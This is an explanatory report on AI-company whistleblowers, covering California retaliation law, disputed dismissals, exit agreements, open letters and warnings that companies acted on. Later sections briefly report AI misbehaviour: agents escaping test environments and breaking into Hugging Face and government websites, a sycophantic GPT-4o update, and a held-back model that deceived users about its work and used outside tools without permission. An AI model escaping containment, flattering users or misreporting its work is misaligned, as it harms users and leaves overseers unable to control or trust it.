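
A good test of retaliation is whether the employer would still have dismissed the employee if they had kept quiet. Nobody can observe this directly, so the law sets out what each side must prove.

### California's test

California's general whistleblower law, Labor Code section 1102.5 (reproduced in full on the legal website FindLaw), forbids an employer to retaliate against an employee for reporting what the employee has reasonable cause to believe is a violation of a law or regulation. The report must go to a government agency, to someone with authority over the employee, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The law applies even when making such reports is part of the employee's job, which helps safety staff. It also protects employees whose employer suspects they have made a report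 or are about to make one.

Section 1102.6 divides the burden of proof into two steps:

1. The employee must show that retaliation was a contributing factor in the dismissal. The standard is a preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not.
2. If the employee succeeds, the employer must show that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. The standard here is clear and convincing evidence, which means highly probable.

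California's model jury instruction, the Judicial Council's *CACI No. 4604. Affirmative Defense* (2025), adds that the employer must show it would have dismissed the person anyway "at that time". Showing that it would have dismissed them six months later is not enough.

For years some courts ignored section 1102.6 and used an older test that required the employee to prove that the employer's stated reason was a pretext. The California Supreme Court ended this in a case brought by Wallen Lawson, who looked after the paint maker PPG's products in Lowe's hardware stores. He said his supervisor had ordered him to tint slow-selling paint to shades no customer wanted, so that Lowe's would have to sell it at a discount and PPG would not have to buy it back. Lawson complained twice to an anonymous ethics hotline. PPG investigated and eventually told the supervisor to stop, but left him in charge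 of evaluating Lawson. Lawson often missed his sales targets. Some months later the supervisor and the supervisor's boss recommended dismissing Lawson, and PPG dismissed him.

A federal trial court rejected Lawson's claim because he had not produced enough evidence that PPG used his poor performance as a pretext for firing him. Justice Kruger explained in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (2022) that Lawson did not need to prove pretext. An employee can meet the first burden of proof by showing that retaliation contributed to the decision, even if the employer also had a genuine reason. The employee must still prove retaliatory intent, so a manager who never knew about a concern cannot have retaliated for it. The 2022 ruling settled which test applies, but not whether PPG had retaliated.

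Whether the stated reason is true is therefore a separate question from whether the dismissal was retaliation. A company that dismisses an employee over a real leak may still have retaliated, if the employee's complaint to the board helped turn a warning into a dismissal. The company can then avoid liability only by proving that it would have dismissed the employee for the leak alone.

Under section 98.6, also on FindLaw, a court must presume in favour of the employee's claim if the employer retaliated within 90 days of the protected activity. The employer can rebut the presumption, though the section does not specify how much evidence that takes. The presumption took effect on 1 January 2024, according to the law firm LCW. It applies to whistleblowing under section 1102.5 because section 98.6 names Chapter 5 of the Labor Code, which contains section 1102.5.

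SB 53 uses the same two steps and standards of proof for covered employees. Under its section 1107.1, which FindLaw reproduces, a judge can also grant temporary relief before trial, and must consider whether the employer's conduct would deter other covered employees from using their rights. But Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* shows that SB 53's protections are in a new Chapter 5.1, which section 98.6 does not mention. As the two laws are worded, a covered employee who relies only on SB 53 therefore does not get the 90-day presumption.

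### Dangers that break no law

These rules help only an employee whose warning the law protects. Suppose a researcher warns that a model could help someone build a weapon, and a manager fires the researcher the next morning and admits why. Section 1102.5 may still not protect the researcher, because the warning was about a danger rather than a violation of the law. SB 53 protects some warnings of this kind.

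| What the employee reports | Who can claim protection | 90-day presumption |
|---|---|---|
| A suspected breach of the law, including SB 53's own rules | Any employee, under section 1102.5 | Yes, through section 98.6 |
| A catastrophic risk that breaks no law | Covered employees of frontier developers, under SB 53 | Apparently not |
| A smaller danger that breaks no law | Nobody, under either law | No |

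SB 53 added only the protection in the second row, which is narrow. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a risk of 49 deaths would fall below the threshold, whereas New York protects employees who report a significant danger to even one person. AI companies often hire contractors to test their models, but California's whistleblower laws cover only employees, and only those whose contracts come under California law. An engineer in Seattle or London may have no claim under them. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed who is protected by SB 53.

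The penalties are also small for companies of this size. LawAI notes that the state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. An employee's lawsuit is a more serious threat, because a court can award damages and lawyers' fees.

In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that could protect staff in every state. Its original text would protect employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. It would also cover reports of security lapses that could let a foreign entity steal AI technology. Congress had not passed the bill by August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues were urging legislators to strengthen the proposals before them.

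If OpenAI really told Leopold Aschenbrenner that his memo to its directors was why it was firing him rather than just warning him, he would have strong evidence that the memo contributed to his dismissal. But weak security is not necessarily illegal, so a court might have rejected his claim without weighing that evidence. SB 53 did not exist in 2024, and to use it today he would have to explain how stolen model weights could lead to a catastrophe as the act defines it. His warning fits the description in the federal bill almost exactly.

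### Signs to look for

Managers seldom write down that they are dismissing someone for complaining, so courts and careful readers have to rely on indirect evidence.

Timing is useful evidence if the decision-maker knew about the concern and little else happened between the concern and the dismissal. In OpenAI's case, METR's report and The Information's article came out about a month before the company dismissed the three researchers. On 9 September, about three weeks before the dismissals, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) sent a letter asking why OpenAI had given METR and Redwood data from only a limited period, and cited one of Korbak's posts in a footnote. Any of these events could have made the company more worried about leaks or more hostile to critics, so the dates fit both explanations.

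Another sign of retaliation is a change in the employer's stated reason. An employer that replaces its explanation when challenged seems to be looking for an excuse. Adding detail to the same explanation is different. OpenAI gave the mishandling of sensitive information as its reason for the autumn dismissals in both a Tech Times UK report on 2 October and an Associated Press report a week later, although by then it was also alleging a breach of trust. This consistency counts only slightly in OpenAI's favour, because a company can easily repeat a short statement.

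The best evidence is often how the employer treated other people who did the same thing. If ten researchers shared similar drafts with outsiders and only the one who had written to the board was fired, the draft probably doesn't explain the firing. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI dismissed Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning, at the same time as Aschenbrenner. This suggests that OpenAI was punishing suspected leakers whether or not they had gone to the board. But it was unclear what either man had leaked, and Izmailov had also spent time on the safety team, so the comparison is weak evidence.

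It also matters whether the employee could have known the rule. A written rule that managers were already enforcing before the employee raised the concern supports the employer. If staff routinely broke the rule in front of managers, or a manager first explained it at the dismissal meeting, that supports the employee.

Finally, an employer that gives its reasons in writing when it dismisses someone commits itself to an account that others can check. Refusing to do so is weak evidence of retaliation, since lawyers often advise managers to write as little as possible, but it lets the employer choose a better reason later.

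### Four disputes compared

In this table, "unknown" means that neither side has made the fact public.

| | Aschenbrenner, OpenAI, 2024 | Kim, xAI, 2025 | Beiermeister, OpenAI, January 2026 | Korbak, Balesni and Wang, OpenAI, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated reason | Leaking | A project was "not working out", according to Kim | Sexual discrimination against a male colleague | Mishandling sensitive information |
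| Time since the concern | Months after the memo to directors | Weeks after a written report; three days after a meeting with Musk | Weeks | About a month after METR's report; no dated warning that managers rejected |
| Did the reason change? | Leaking remained the main reason; he says OpenAI also cited the earlier warning | Kim says so but does not list the versions | No known change | Same basic reason, with more detail later |
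| Did others face the same penalty? | Izmailov did, for alleged leaking; Aschenbrenner says such sharing was common | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Was the rule clear beforehand? | Disputed | No known rule involved | The general rule was; the alleged conduct is unknown | Disputed |
| Were the reasons in writing? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Korbak says his were not; Balesni has asked for a letter |

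Kim has the strongest case on timing, and xAI itself has given no public reason for dismissing him. But nearly everything in his column comes from his own complaint. The long gap between Aschenbrenner's memo and his dismissal weakens his case, though it would hardly matter if notes of the dismissal meeting confirmed that OpenAI had cited the memo.

Beiermeister's case is the hardest to judge. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove her dismissal was retaliation, and that her former coworkers will draw their own conclusions from this. Sayidali and colleagues are probably right that the difficulty discourages staff from speaking up, but it is not evidence against OpenAI. The public would know just as little if the company had investigated a serious discrimination complaint and found it true.

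Beiermeister or the three researchers might not win a case in California even with strong signs of retaliation. Beiermeister would need to show that she had reported something she reasonably believed was illegal, such as exposing children to sexual material. A dispute over whether adults should have erotic chatbots would not be enough. Neither law would protect Korbak for what he told METR, even if OpenAI dismissed him purely for that.

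### Charges of mishandling information

OpenAI accused Aschenbrenner and the three researchers of mishandling information, and Google made similar accusations against Margaret Mitchell and Blake Lemoine. This charge is useful to an employer that wants to get rid of a critic, because anyone who has spent a few years at an AI company has probably sent a file to the wrong person or saved one in the wrong place, and a thorough search of their records will find it. Zvi, summarising Aschenbrenner's account, wrote that OpenAI had gone on a "fishing expedition" for a reason to fire him.

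The reason for the search is therefore important. A company that found its plans in a newspaper and then checked everyone who had access to them was investigating a leak, but if it searched only the records of an employee who had just complained, it was more likely investigating the employee. A dated request to the IT department, with the reason for the search and the names of the people it covered, could show which kind of investigation it was.

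When a company accuses a dismissed whistleblower of mishandling documents, the accusation may well be true. People who want to warn others have more reason than their colleagues to copy and share documents. A sceptical director will want evidence, and a researcher who wants an outside opinion on a safety plan has to show someone the plan. An employee who expects to lose access to company email may save messages to prove they gave a warning. Whistleblowers would therefore face this accusation more often than other staff even if every employer were honest, so its recurrence does not show that companies are making it up.

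Even a true charge can be a pretext. If managers had long tolerated the same lapse in employees who never raised concerns, the lapse does not explain the dismissal. The seriousness of the lapse also matters. Almost anyone would be fired for sending a rival the design of an unreleased model, but forgetting to remove an internal link from a draft would not normally lead to dismissal.

The charge can also defeat a legal claim. Section 1102.5 does not apply when an employer acts against someone for breaching the confidentiality of trade secrets or of communications with lawyers. AI companies can plausibly call much of their research a trade secret. Section 1107.1 of SB 53 has no such exception, but it protects disclosures only to public authorities and certain people inside the company. An employee who sends a confidential document to an outside evaluator without permission therefore takes a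 much bigger legal risk than one who describes the same danger to a supervisor.

### Why employers give so few details

Companies have some good reasons not to explain a dismissal publicly. A dismissal may involve other people, such as a colleague who complained of discrimination or a witness who spoke to investigators in confidence. If a company reveals their evidence, the next victim or witness may stay silent. A detailed public accusation could also make it hard for the dismissed employee to find another job.

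Employers also expect lawsuits. A dismissed employee's lawyer will compare every public statement with the company's records and present any difference as a change in the company's reason for the dismissal, so the safest statement is short and vague, even when the company has nothing to hide. OpenAI has another reason to be careful about what it says about the three researchers, because California has since sued it over the Hugging Face attack that Korbak and Balesni helped investigate. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. Anything the company says about why it stopped trusting its own investigators could become evidence in that case.

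The same silence would protect a company that had retaliated. An employer can publicly deny retaliation without giving evidence, but in a California court it would have to produce its evidence or lose once the employee had proved that retaliation contributed to the dismissal.

Employees can remove some of an employer's reasons for staying silent by giving up their own privacy, as Balesni did when he publicly asked for a letter of reasons. Beiermeister could remove fewer of those reasons, because the colleague who accused her also has a right to privacy.

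## Why some staff stopped using internal routes and spoke publicly

Staff who resign do not have to prove why they left, and in principle they can tell anyone their reasons. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements could make speaking out very expensive. The terms became public in the same week that Jan Leike, one of the company's most senior safety researchers, left and described a long dispute with its leaders.

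### Jan Leike and the promised computing power

Leike and Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's superalignment team. When OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, it promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the work over the next four years.

Leike announced his resignation in mid-May 2024, within hours of Sutskever's. He wrote in a thread on X on 17 May that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time, until they reached a breaking point. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research. He also said that safety had taken second place to "shiny products", and that OpenAI should put much more effort into security, monitoring and preparing for the next generations of models.

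Leike led a team and could argue with the company's leaders in person, so his concern reached them. They either disagreed or did not agree strongly enough to move processors from other projects.

Leike gave no figures. Fortune reported on 21 May, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for processors and that the team never got close to 20%. The promise covered only 20% of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, so if the company's total then grew fivefold, the promised amount would be 4% of the new total. The promise also set no yearly minimum, so OpenAI could have planned to deliver most of the computing power near the end of the four years. But the company dissolved the team after ten months and moved its remaining members into other research groups. A log of the team's requests and the replies would show how far short OpenAI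 had fallen by then.

Altman replied the same day. He agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. A day later Altman and Greg Brockman published a longer response. They defended the company's record on safety and accepted that safety work might delay future releases, but they did not say how much computing power the team had received. Leike joined Anthropic before the end of the month.

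### How OpenAI's exit agreements worked

OpenAI threatened to take away equity that departing staff already owned unless they promised not to criticise the company, whereas many employers pay extra for such a promise. Much of its employees' pay came as equity, a stake in the company that vests, or becomes theirs, in stages. OpenAI's documents allowed it to cancel the vested equity of a former employee who did not sign a general release. The release contained a non-disparagement agreement with no end date and forbade the person to reveal that the agreement existed.

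Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, told the New York Times that he had urged Altman to shift effort towards safety, and that Altman had said he agreed but little had changed. Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the release. He valued his vested equity at about $1.7 million, most of his family's net worth, and was prepared to lose all of it.

Kokotajlo wrote about his decision on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, and on 17 May Kelsey Piper of Vox reported the terms. Altman responded the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said that the clause embarrassed him, that he had not known about it, and that the company had been revising its exit paperwork for about a month. Piper then published company documents that gave OpenAI the power to cancel equity, some of them signed by Altman. His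 signature shows that he had formally approved this power, but it does not prove that he was lying, because a chief executive may sign a long corporate document without reading every clause.

On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed, so Kokotajlo could keep his. It also released them from their non-disparagement agreements, except where those agreements were mutual. If Altman's dates are right, OpenAI began revising the terms at about the time Kokotajlo refused to sign, so his refusal may have prompted the change. But former staff did not learn that they were free to speak until after Vox had published the terms, and the bad publicity is the most likely reason they learned so quickly.

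The agreements weakened internal complaints indirectly. Employees could still complain to a manager, but a manager who rejected a complaint could expect the employee to leave quietly.

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement agreements. After LessWrong users raised the subject in summer 2024, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied there that the company had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity and had been removing them since 1 June, about a week after OpenAI withdrew its own. He also said the company would not enforce the old agreements against people who raised safety concerns, and that anyone who had signed one was free to say so. He regretted that some agreements had been unclear about this.

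These terms were much milder than OpenAI's, since nobody stood to lose equity they had earned. But a non-disparagement agreement can mislead the public if the person who signed it thinks they must keep it secret. People unaware of the agreement won't know to discount a former employee's praise or silence, and may take either as a sign that all is well.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Kokotajlo signed it by name, while six others signed anonymously. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

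1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or take away vested equity because of such criticism.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous process through which current and former staff can raise concerns about risks with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise these concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
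4. It will not retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signatories argued that AI companies knew far more than the public about what their systems could do and how well their safeguards worked, and had little duty to share it. Confidentiality agreements left staff with nobody to tell except the company that might be ignoring the problem, and whistleblower law did not solve this. They still saw a use for internal channels, and accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should try it before going public.

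The fourth principle drew the most serious objection. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, argued on X that it would in effect let safety staff disclose confidential information whenever they thought it right, and that this could be dangerous even if their motives were good. A detailed account of a model's weakness could help an attacker as much as a regulator. The letter limits the principle to cases where other processes have failed, but it does not specify who decides that. An employee may sincerely believe the process has failed even though the company investigated the warning properly before rejecting it.

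The second principle partly addresses this problem. An independent organisation with a duty of confidentiality could examine the secret information and judge the warning without publishing anything. If it agreed with the employee and the company still did nothing, public disclosure would be much easier to defend.

The letter also listed dangers ranging from greater inequality to human extinction, but it described no specific incident and identified no warning that a company had ignored. Confidentiality agreements probably explain some of this caution. Yet details make a warning easier to check. For example, on the day the letter came out, Kokotajlo told the New York Times about the unapproved GPT-4 test in India. Microsoft first denied that it had used the model there, then confirmed it.

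California has since written part of the second principle into law through SB 53, but the fourth remains a request.

### The complaint about OpenAI's contracts

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US investment law, about OpenAI's agreements with staff. They alleged that OpenAI required staff to get its consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up the rewards that the SEC pays to successful whistleblowers. SEC rules forbid impeding anyone from reporting possible violations to the agency. The SEC could therefore largely assess the complaint by reading the contracts, without judging how dangerous AI was.

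OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected the right to make such reports and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit paperwork. The reply did not directly address the allegations about consent and rewards. The SEC had penalized a similar clause in 2023, when it fined Monolith Resources, another privately held company, $225,000 over separation agreements that made departing staff waive whistleblower rewards.

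There is no public sign that the SEC took action against OpenAI over the complaint. The agency often closes inquiries without announcing them, so its silence could mean that it found nothing wrong or never looked closely.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in 2026. At both companies he worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and explained why in a thread on X, reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026).

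Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought that many people at OpenAI had not really grasped the stakes, and that people at Anthropic had, but believed they had to reach superintelligence first because nobody else would act responsibly. He called this a gamble that "should not be launched from a private company's Slack".

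Coxon acknowledged that he had revealed no secrets, and he had planned the publicity. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* reported that he gave the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he told Axios he had left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested. He therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's share price by exaggerating the power of its technology. He still held equity in OpenAI, but he criticised that company more harshly than Anthropic.

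#### Whether he had complained internally

No public account establishes whether Coxon raised his concerns inside Anthropic first. Neither his thread nor the reports of his interviews with Axios and WIRED mention a complaint to a manager, a hotline or the board. He wrote that he had heard executives and senior researchers express fear in private, so he may well have discussed the danger with colleagues, but that wouldn't show that he asked anyone to act on it. Unless evidence of such a request emerges, nobody can fairly say that Anthropic ignored him.

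He might also have struggled to write a report that a compliance office could investigate. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. In his WIRED interview, summarised in *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026), he called Anthropic "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI and said he did not think it was currently cutting corners. This is hard to reconcile with his statement that neither company was acting responsibly, unless he meant that taking part in the race was irresponsible however carefully a company did it. He expected that pressure to keep up would eventually force even a careful company to skip oversight steps.

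#### What Anthropic and its staff answered

According to Gonzales, Anthropic told WIRED that it had always acknowledged both the benefits and the dangers of advanced AI, and pointed to its research on how models reach their decisions. It also argued that AI developers could benefit from legally enforceable ways to coordinate the development and release of more powerful models. Coxon wanted something similar, beginning with an agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI to restrict AI systems that improve themselves.

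Two current employees went further. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. He believed the company was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, stressed that he was speaking for himself and wrote that more senior employees were more concerned (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

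If Marks is right, Anthropic's leaders would have learned little from an internal warning by Coxon about extinction. The posts are weaker evidence about the danger itself, because Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate and colleagues who read the same research and talk every day may share the same mistakes.

Both also showed that staff could criticise the company's position publicly without resigning. News reports mention no action against either of them. But both are senior, and their criticism was consistent with what Anthropic had said about AI's dangers, so a junior employee criticising a particular decision could not count on the same tolerance.

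### What followed in Congress and New York

*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for action within three days of Coxon's thread. Representative Ted Lieu promoted his bipartisan bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems. Senator Bernie Sanders said that he and Representative Greg Casar would introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee. House Republican leaders showed no sign of urgency, and the House had only four days of business left before the November elections. None of these bills had become law by early December.

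One senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that people who made such extreme predictions usually undermined their own credibility. This is a drawback of speaking publicly about extinction. Legislators cannot easily check a forecast about systems that do not exist yet, whereas after a warning like Robbie Miller's at Uber they can ask the company for its accident records.

Company leaders responded faster than Congress. *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) reports that within days of the resignation, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Altman and Musk said they agreed that AI development needed to slow down. Coxon's thread probably affected when they said it, but the idea had been gaining support for weeks. Two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written in favour of voluntary steps to slow down and of binding rules. Coxon told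 WIRED that his warning had spread mainly because it came after several incidents in which AI systems had escaped from test environments.

On 5 October Coxon testified before all 51 members of the New York City Council, at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin. Kokotajlo also testified, as did Alex Turner, who had tried to stop Google's Pentagon deal from inside the company. *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026) reported that Coxon appeared voluntarily, whereas the council had subpoenaed the other two. A subpoena can help a former employee, because it is harder to accuse someone of seeking attention when the law compels them to answer. Kokotajlo told the council that OpenAI had taken days to find out that its agents had reached the open internet before the Hugging Face break-in.

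The council was considering ten AI bills. One proposal would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay for breaking the law. This might encourage an employee to report a hidden violation, but it would do nothing for someone like Coxon, who did not accuse Anthropic of breaking any law.

### A letter with more than 1,300 signatures

Six weeks before Coxon resigned, AI company staff raised a similar concern without leaving their jobs. On 28 July 2026 they published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow down AI development if that ever becomes necessary. More than 1,200 people, including senior executives, had signed by the next day, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures a few days later and named Pachocki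 and Sutskever among the signatories.

The letter came a week after OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face break-in. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the incident had made OpenAI pause its own training, and that he later told a podcast that companies might have to "pace the rate of AI development" so that society could adapt. OpenAI also published a statement supporting government-led work on such tools, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

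Signing a letter like this carries much less risk than reporting a concern alone. A company would find it hard to punish hundreds of employees, and awkward to punish any of them for agreeing with its own chief scientist. An employee who tells a manager that the company should slow down will probably hear that competitors would overtake it. The signatories, who worked for competing companies, answered that objection in advance by asking for something that would apply to all of those companies.

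But executives and junior researchers at several companies will all sign a text only if it leaves out most of what they disagree about. *Pacing the Frontier* asked for the ability to slow down, without asking anyone to do so yet, so people who thought development should stop immediately could sign it alongside people who thought it might never need to. The number of signatures is therefore good evidence that staff wanted the option, but weak evidence of how many shared Coxon's view that the companies were already behaving irresponsibly. Some may also have signed because their superiors had.

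A collective letter is also a poor way to report a specific danger. Nobody has to investigate it or reply to its signers, and it can't safely include confidential details. An engineer who finds a vulnerability in a test environment still needs someone inside the company to fix it.

### When the complaint is about the whole strategy

Staff could take some of these concerns to an obvious person or team inside the company, but in other cases they were asking for a change that no chief executive or board could make alone.

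| Concern | Who inside could resolve it | Help needed from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Leike's team had too little computing power | Chief executive or board | None |
| OpenAI could cancel the vested equity of former staff | Chief executive or board | None, though publicity seems to have speeded up the change |
| OpenAI should shift its effort towards safety (Kokotajlo) | Chief executive or board, at the risk of falling behind | Possibly an agreement with competitors |
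| Companies are racing to build superintelligence (Coxon) | The board could withdraw only its own company | An agreement between companies, or a law |

Complaints about strategy are poorly suited to a process like OpenAI's, in which compliance staff check who is making a decision and how well informed they are. If an employee complains that the company should not be building superintelligence at all, compliance staff may well find no broken rule or missing information, since the chief executive and the board have thought about the danger and decided to continue. Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo, by contrast, described weaknesses that directors could order the company to fix.

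A board has the authority to change its company's strategy, but Marks wrote that companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors. Axios described this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off slowing down together. An employee who persuades one board to stop may just hand the lead to a company that cares less about safety.

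If a company would gladly slow down once it was sure the others had, it mainly needs a reliable way to check on them, such as inspections of large training runs. If it would secretly race ahead while the others waited, inspections would also need penalties. Employees can provide evidence of which is true, because they hear how executives talk about competitors in private. Coxon told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead. If so, some of the pressure to race came from inside the company, and its own leaders could have reduced it.

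Staff can also break a broad objection into decisions that someone inside the company can make. At the New York hearing, Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said that companies should not train a model without an extremely strong case that people can keep it under control. On 28 August, according to Nolan's report on Coxon's resignation, OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. An employee worried about the race could ask who had written that case for the new model, who had checked it, and what result would make the company stop. The board's Safety and Security Committee could demand the written case even if it had no view on whether the industry should slow down.

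Coxon also made a narrower complaint, telling the council that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that staff no longer check it very carefully. A manager could act on that without waiting for competitors or Congress, by requiring a proper review of any change to the systems that contain and monitor the models. There is no public record of whether Coxon asked a manager to do this.

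## Concerns that companies recorded and acted on

Most evidence of warnings that worked comes from what companies publish about themselves. The public might never have heard about Coxon's complaint, for example, if a manager at Anthropic had responded by requiring a proper review of AI-written code. One of the most detailed company accounts describes a ChatGPT update that OpenAI released in April 2025 despite the doubts of some of its own testers.

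### The GPT-4o testers

The update made GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update got through review. Before a release, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as maths and coding, and experienced staff spent time talking to the model in what the company called "vibe checks". It also ran safety tests, which could block a launch but mostly covered harm that a malicious user might cause. Finally, it ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with reactions to the old version. No test measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

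Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and none of them explicitly mentioned sycophancy. The automated tests looked good, and users in the A/B test liked the new version. OpenAI considered holding back the update on the testers' judgement alone but decided to launch it.

The favourable numbers were weaker evidence than they seemed. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The A/B tests also used such ratings, so a model that had learned to please users was likely to do well in them. The testers instead compared the model's behaviour with OpenAI's written principles, which discourage sycophancy.

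OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a mistake lasting a few days could affect many of them.

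The testers' concern reached the people who could stop the launch. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was putting the metrics ahead of the testers' judgment. That is fair, but the testers' description, "slightly off", didn't give a manager much to act on. OpenAI could have delayed the update for a few days and asked the testers for examples. It already had researchers studying emotional reliance on chatbots, and they might have recognised the problem from a handful of conversations.

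After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's honesty, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy to its reviews. The promise does not specify how many testers must object or who weighs their opinion against the numbers. OpenAI is unlikely to have meant that a single tester's objection would stop any release, so managers still have a lot of discretion.

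OpenAI has not published the testers' notes, but its admission that it overruled them is credible because it embarrasses the company. OpenAI changed the rule only after the public had seen the fault, much as Microsoft did with Copilot Designer's filters.

### The model OpenAI held back in autumn 2026

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) attributed the decision to concerns that researchers had raised during internal testing. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) also attributed it to concerns "voiced by its researchers", but described it as a delay.

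Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was more deceptive with users about what it had and had not done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

Jain cited test results, while the reporters emphasised researchers' concerns. The two accounts are compatible, since researchers run the tests and report the bad scores. But neither report describes a researcher arguing with a manager who wanted to launch. The episode is good evidence that OpenAI would give up a release when its own tests went badly, but much weaker evidence that one employee's unwelcome opinion could have stopped it.

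OpenAI had other reasons for caution that week. A release that went wrong would have been unusually embarrassing because the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation, and because AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day.

The decision is still consistent with the 2025 promise, which listed deception among the faults that could block a launch. OpenAI had also started giving such tests more power. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra mentions an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use. In August the company had paused parts of its work on Astra over cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically for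 that reason.

Three days after OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals of Korbak, Balesni and Wang. No public evidence shows whether any of them was among the researchers who had raised concerns about the model.

### Anthropic's lapses in following its own policy

In October 2024 Anthropic published the results of its first review of how well it had followed its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy's web page still lists the four shortcomings identified in that review (Anthropic, 2026).

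| Shortcoming | Anthropic's explanation | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| It finished a set of model tests three days after the three-month deadline | The extra time made the tests better | Extended the interval to six months |
| It replaced the policy's placeholder tests of autonomy without updating the policy | The new tests were stronger, and the rule was ambiguous | Clarified the rule |
| Some tests left out basic ways of getting a model's best performance, such as asking it to reason step by step | The risk of seriously underestimating the models was low | Began tracking such gaps |
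| Tests in one area were not designed to establish the policy's sixfold safety margin | Its methods could not predict the margin confidently | Noted the problem in the new policy |

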